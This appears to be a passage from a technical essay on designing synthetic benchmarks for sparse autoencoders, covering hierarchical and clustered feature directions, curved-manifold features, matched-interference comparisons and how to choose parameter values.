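Changing α also changes the children's length, and so their energy. If the children have length one, the penalty threshold for merging them becomes (1 − c)k/(k − 1), where k is the number of active children and c is the cosine between siblings. With five active children, the threshold is 0.625 at c = 0.5 and 0.125 at c = 0.9, so the more similar siblings merge at one-fifth of the penalty.

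Zhang and colleagues report that their formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 combinations of family size and α they tested. This is weak evidence because the check compares the same two costs from which they derived the formula and involves no SAE. They also trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations, and the switch came within one step of the predicted setting in 12. All four misses were in families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the offsets. Each test had one family in 64 dimensions, with perpendicular offsets, so none involved superposition.

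Other tests, such as those of Chanin and colleagues, put the hierarchy only in the firing pattern and keep the directions perpendicular. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* traces this approach to earlier work on tree-structured sparse coding.

Combining both kinds of hierarchy creates a scoring problem. Suppose a child fires only with its parent and its direction leans towards the parent's, so that d_child = q d_parent + √(1 − q²) r, with r perpendicular to d_parent. If the strengths are s_parent and s_child, the activation is

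(s_parent + q s_child) d_parent + √(1 − q²) s_child r

An SAE that learns d_parent and r therefore reconstructs the data perfectly with two latents, as does one that learns the planted pair. A penalty on firing values favours the planted pair, but TopK favours neither. At q = 0.71 the latent along r has a cosine of 0.71 with the planted child, so a recovery rate with a threshold of 0.8 would count the child as missed despite the perfect reconstruction.

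### Crowded axes and offsets

The following steps crowd a dictionary towards some axes without creating tight groups:

1. Choose D shares s_1 to s_D that add up to 1.
2. For each feature, draw D independent Gaussian numbers and multiply the j-th by √s_j.
3. Scale the vector to length one, and apply the same random rotation to every vector so that the crowded axes don't coincide with coordinates.

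D_eff is then roughly 1/(1/N + Σ s_j²), which depends strongly on how fast the shares s_j fall. If the slope of −0.47 that Li and colleagues found in Gemma held for all 768 axes of a dictionary with 16,384 features, D_eff would be about 440. A slope of −1 would give about 40.

For a single crowded axis u, each direction is

d_i = ±√a u + √(1 − a) e_i

where a is the share of squared length on u. Random signs and equal signs give the same D_eff, but equal signs also shift the average activation. With a = 0.1 and 34 active features of strength 1, the mean has a length of about 10.8 along u, and the vector of standard deviations has a length of about 5.8. The outlier severity γ is then 1.8 even though the generator has no offset. An experimenter who wants to test crowding alone should use random signs.

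To test an offset alone, the experimenter can leave the directions random and add a constant vector of length γ‖σ‖ to every activation. In the same example, the offset has a length of about 29 when γ is 5. Simon and colleagues added their offset by raising one coordinate.

### Directions that a small network learns

The experimenter can also let training choose the directions:

1. Choose a source of feature values f, such as a list of which words appear in a passage.
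2. Train a small autoencoder to squeeze f into m dimensions and reconstruct it.
3. Use the columns of its weight matrix W as the planted directions, and the vectors Wf as the activations for the SAE.

The width m and the weight decay set how much the features have to share dimensions. Unlike in random clusters, features become neighbours because they occur together in the data. The columns of W have different lengths, so any random control needs columns with the same lengths as those of W.

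Prieto and colleagues did not train SAEs on their Wikipedia networks, but they list doing so as future work. They also generate artificial data with 12 cyclically correlated features, one for each month. For each input they pick a random month, and each feature fires with log-odds of 5 cos φ − 2, where φ is the angle on a circle between that feature's month and the chosen one. By my calculation, about four of the 12 features fire on each input, so an SAE test would need a constant well below −2 to make firing sparser. Other versions replace the circle with a figure of eight or a sphere.

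Cui and colleagues trained SAEs on directions from a small network. The average number of planted features that activated the same latent fell as the features became rarer. However, the features were independent, so training did not push the network to give related ones similar directions. In their theory, the directions form opposite pairs and polygons. If they retrained the small network for each firing rate, the geometry also changed, so the effect of rarity can't be separated from the effect of geometry.

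### Features that are curves

All these constructions give each feature one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, instead builds synthetic data from 48 shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each shape lies in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and all have the same average size, so that no shape dominates the loss. An activation is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes.

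The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million activations, with k between 3 and 25. For each shape, they picked the n decoder directions that best explained it, decoded with those latents alone, and measured how much of the shape's true contribution they reproduced. They didn't use cosine scores because a circle has no single direction to match. They counted a shape as compactly captured if n was no larger than the dimension of its subspace, which is two for a circle.

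Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three ways an SAE can represent a shape. In shattering, each point on the shape has its own latent. In compact capture, a few latents serve as coordinates for the whole shape. In dilution, points share some latents, but no small group of latents covers the whole shape. As k rose, the SAEs went from shattering to compact capture to dilution.

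It is less clear which k captures the shapes best. The direct measure of capture peaked near k = 4, but the groups of latents that fire together matched the shapes most cleanly at k between about 8 and 16. The higher range is easier to explain because the shapes need about 2.6 dimensions each on average. Describing four of them therefore takes about ten active latents, while k = 4 allows only one per shape. The only value tested below 4 was k = 3, so there is little evidence that capture declines below the peak.

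Strict capture is also impossible for some shapes. The circles are centred on the origin and firing values are not negative, so two latents can cover only the arc between their directions, and a full circle needs at least three. The test probably also has no superposition, because the 48 subspaces need only 126 of the space's 128 dimensions if a line segment takes one dimension.

SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B showed dilution. For concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, adding latents kept improving the reconstruction even when their number was well above the dimension of the concept's subspace. Latents belonging to the same concept were much easier to identify from their firing patterns than from the cosines between their decoder directions. A search for clusters of similar directions can therefore miss a group of latents around one curved feature.

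### A controlled comparison

To test whether close neighbours make features harder to recover, an experimenter should generate the coefficients once and multiply them by several dictionaries of unit vectors. This keeps the firing rates, co-firing and energies identical, so only the geometry differs.

D_eff also has to stay fixed, because it determines the average interference. If features fire independently and equally often with strength 1, the variance of the interference on one feature's reading is about L0 × (1/D_eff − 1/N). A random dictionary can have the same D_eff as a cluster dictionary if the random directions lie in a smaller subspace.

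The test should use a setting where SAEs recover random directions well. The test by Korznikov and colleagues is unsuitable because most SAEs already did so poorly on it that clustering could hardly have made them worse. The easiest test by Choi and colleagues is suitable. It has 3,072 equally frequent features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 features active at once.

The table uses that setting. The clusters have eight features each, with a cosine of 0.5 between siblings.

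| Planted directions | D_eff | ρ_mm | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 768 dimensions | 615 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Clusters, 768 dimensions | 456 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Random, 535 of the 768 dimensions | 456 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Clusters, 384 of the 768 dimensions | 286 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The clusters in 768 dimensions have a mean squared cosine of 2.75/3,072 + 1/768, or 0.00219, which gives a D_eff of 456. A random dictionary in m dimensions has a mean squared cosine of about 1/3,072 + 1/m, which matches the clusters' value when m is 535.

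Comparing the two dictionaries with a D_eff of 456 shows the effect of close neighbours at equal average interference. Comparing the two cluster dictionaries shows the effect of crowding at equal ρ_mm. The usual comparison, between clusters and random directions in the full space, changes both at once.

Raw MCC would be misleading here because a latent along the average of a cluster has a cosine of 0.75 with each of its eight features, compared with only 0.35 when the eight features are nearly perpendicular. Firing F1 and the margin between a feature and its nearest sibling are safer measures. Each dictionary also needs its own reference points, since clustering can make features harder to read even for a perfect decoder. Logistic probes trained on the true labels would show how well a linear encoder could do. Chanin also used an SAE with random weights and a threshold tuned to the intended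 L0, which gives a lower reference.

A second experiment can compare two versions of a dictionary with exactly the same ρ_mm and D_eff. In both versions, features fire in correlated groups of eight. In one, the directions in each group form a cluster, and in the other, the experimenter shuffles which feature gets which direction. Both versions contain the same directions, so any difference in results comes from whether features with neighbouring directions fire together. The same shuffle works for directions learned by a small network, as long as each feature keeps its original length.

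Explained variance isn't comparable between the two versions. If siblings' coefficients have a correlation of 0.3 and their directions have a cosine of 0.5, the total variance in the first version is 1 + 7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.05 times that in the second. An SAE could therefore have a larger squared error in the first version and still explain a larger fraction of the variance.

### Where should the numbers come from?

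Each construction needs parameter values, and nobody knows the true feature directions of a language model. Researchers could copy the values from an SAE trained on a real network, but they would also copy the SAE's errors.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a toy model with known parent and child features. The Matryoshka SAE's latents matched the planted features one to one, while an ordinary SAE's parent and child latents were highly similar to each other. Copying the ordinary SAE's geometry into a synthetic dictionary would therefore add similarity that the planted features did not have. An SAE can also hide similarity by merging two close features. Similarities between learned directions are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true ones. They can also depend on the SAE. When Goodfire's researchers compared different SAEs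 on the same layer of Llama, the decoder directions aligned only weakly.

A sweep needs only a plausible range of values, so an experimenter who doesn't know the true sibling cosine can vary it from 0 to 0.9 and see whether the conclusion changes. If one SAE type does better at every value, the true cosine doesn't matter for choosing between SAE types. If the order reverses at 0.6, researchers know they need to estimate the true cosine. I think a sweep is enough for comparing methods, but it doesn't help much with predicting how many features an SAE recovers from a particular model, because that number depends on where in the range the model lies. A sweep also covers only the properties the experimenter chose to vary, so a sweep over sibling cosines wouldn't test curved features.

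Researchers can set some parameters without an SAE, by measuring γ directly from activations and taking word co-occurrence from text. For the others, they could train the same type of SAE on the planted data and on the real network, then discard any planted values whose learned dictionary has a very different D_eff or ρ_mm from the real network's. More than one set of values might remain, because perpendicular parent and child features that fire together can produce the same learned clusters as features whose directions really are close.
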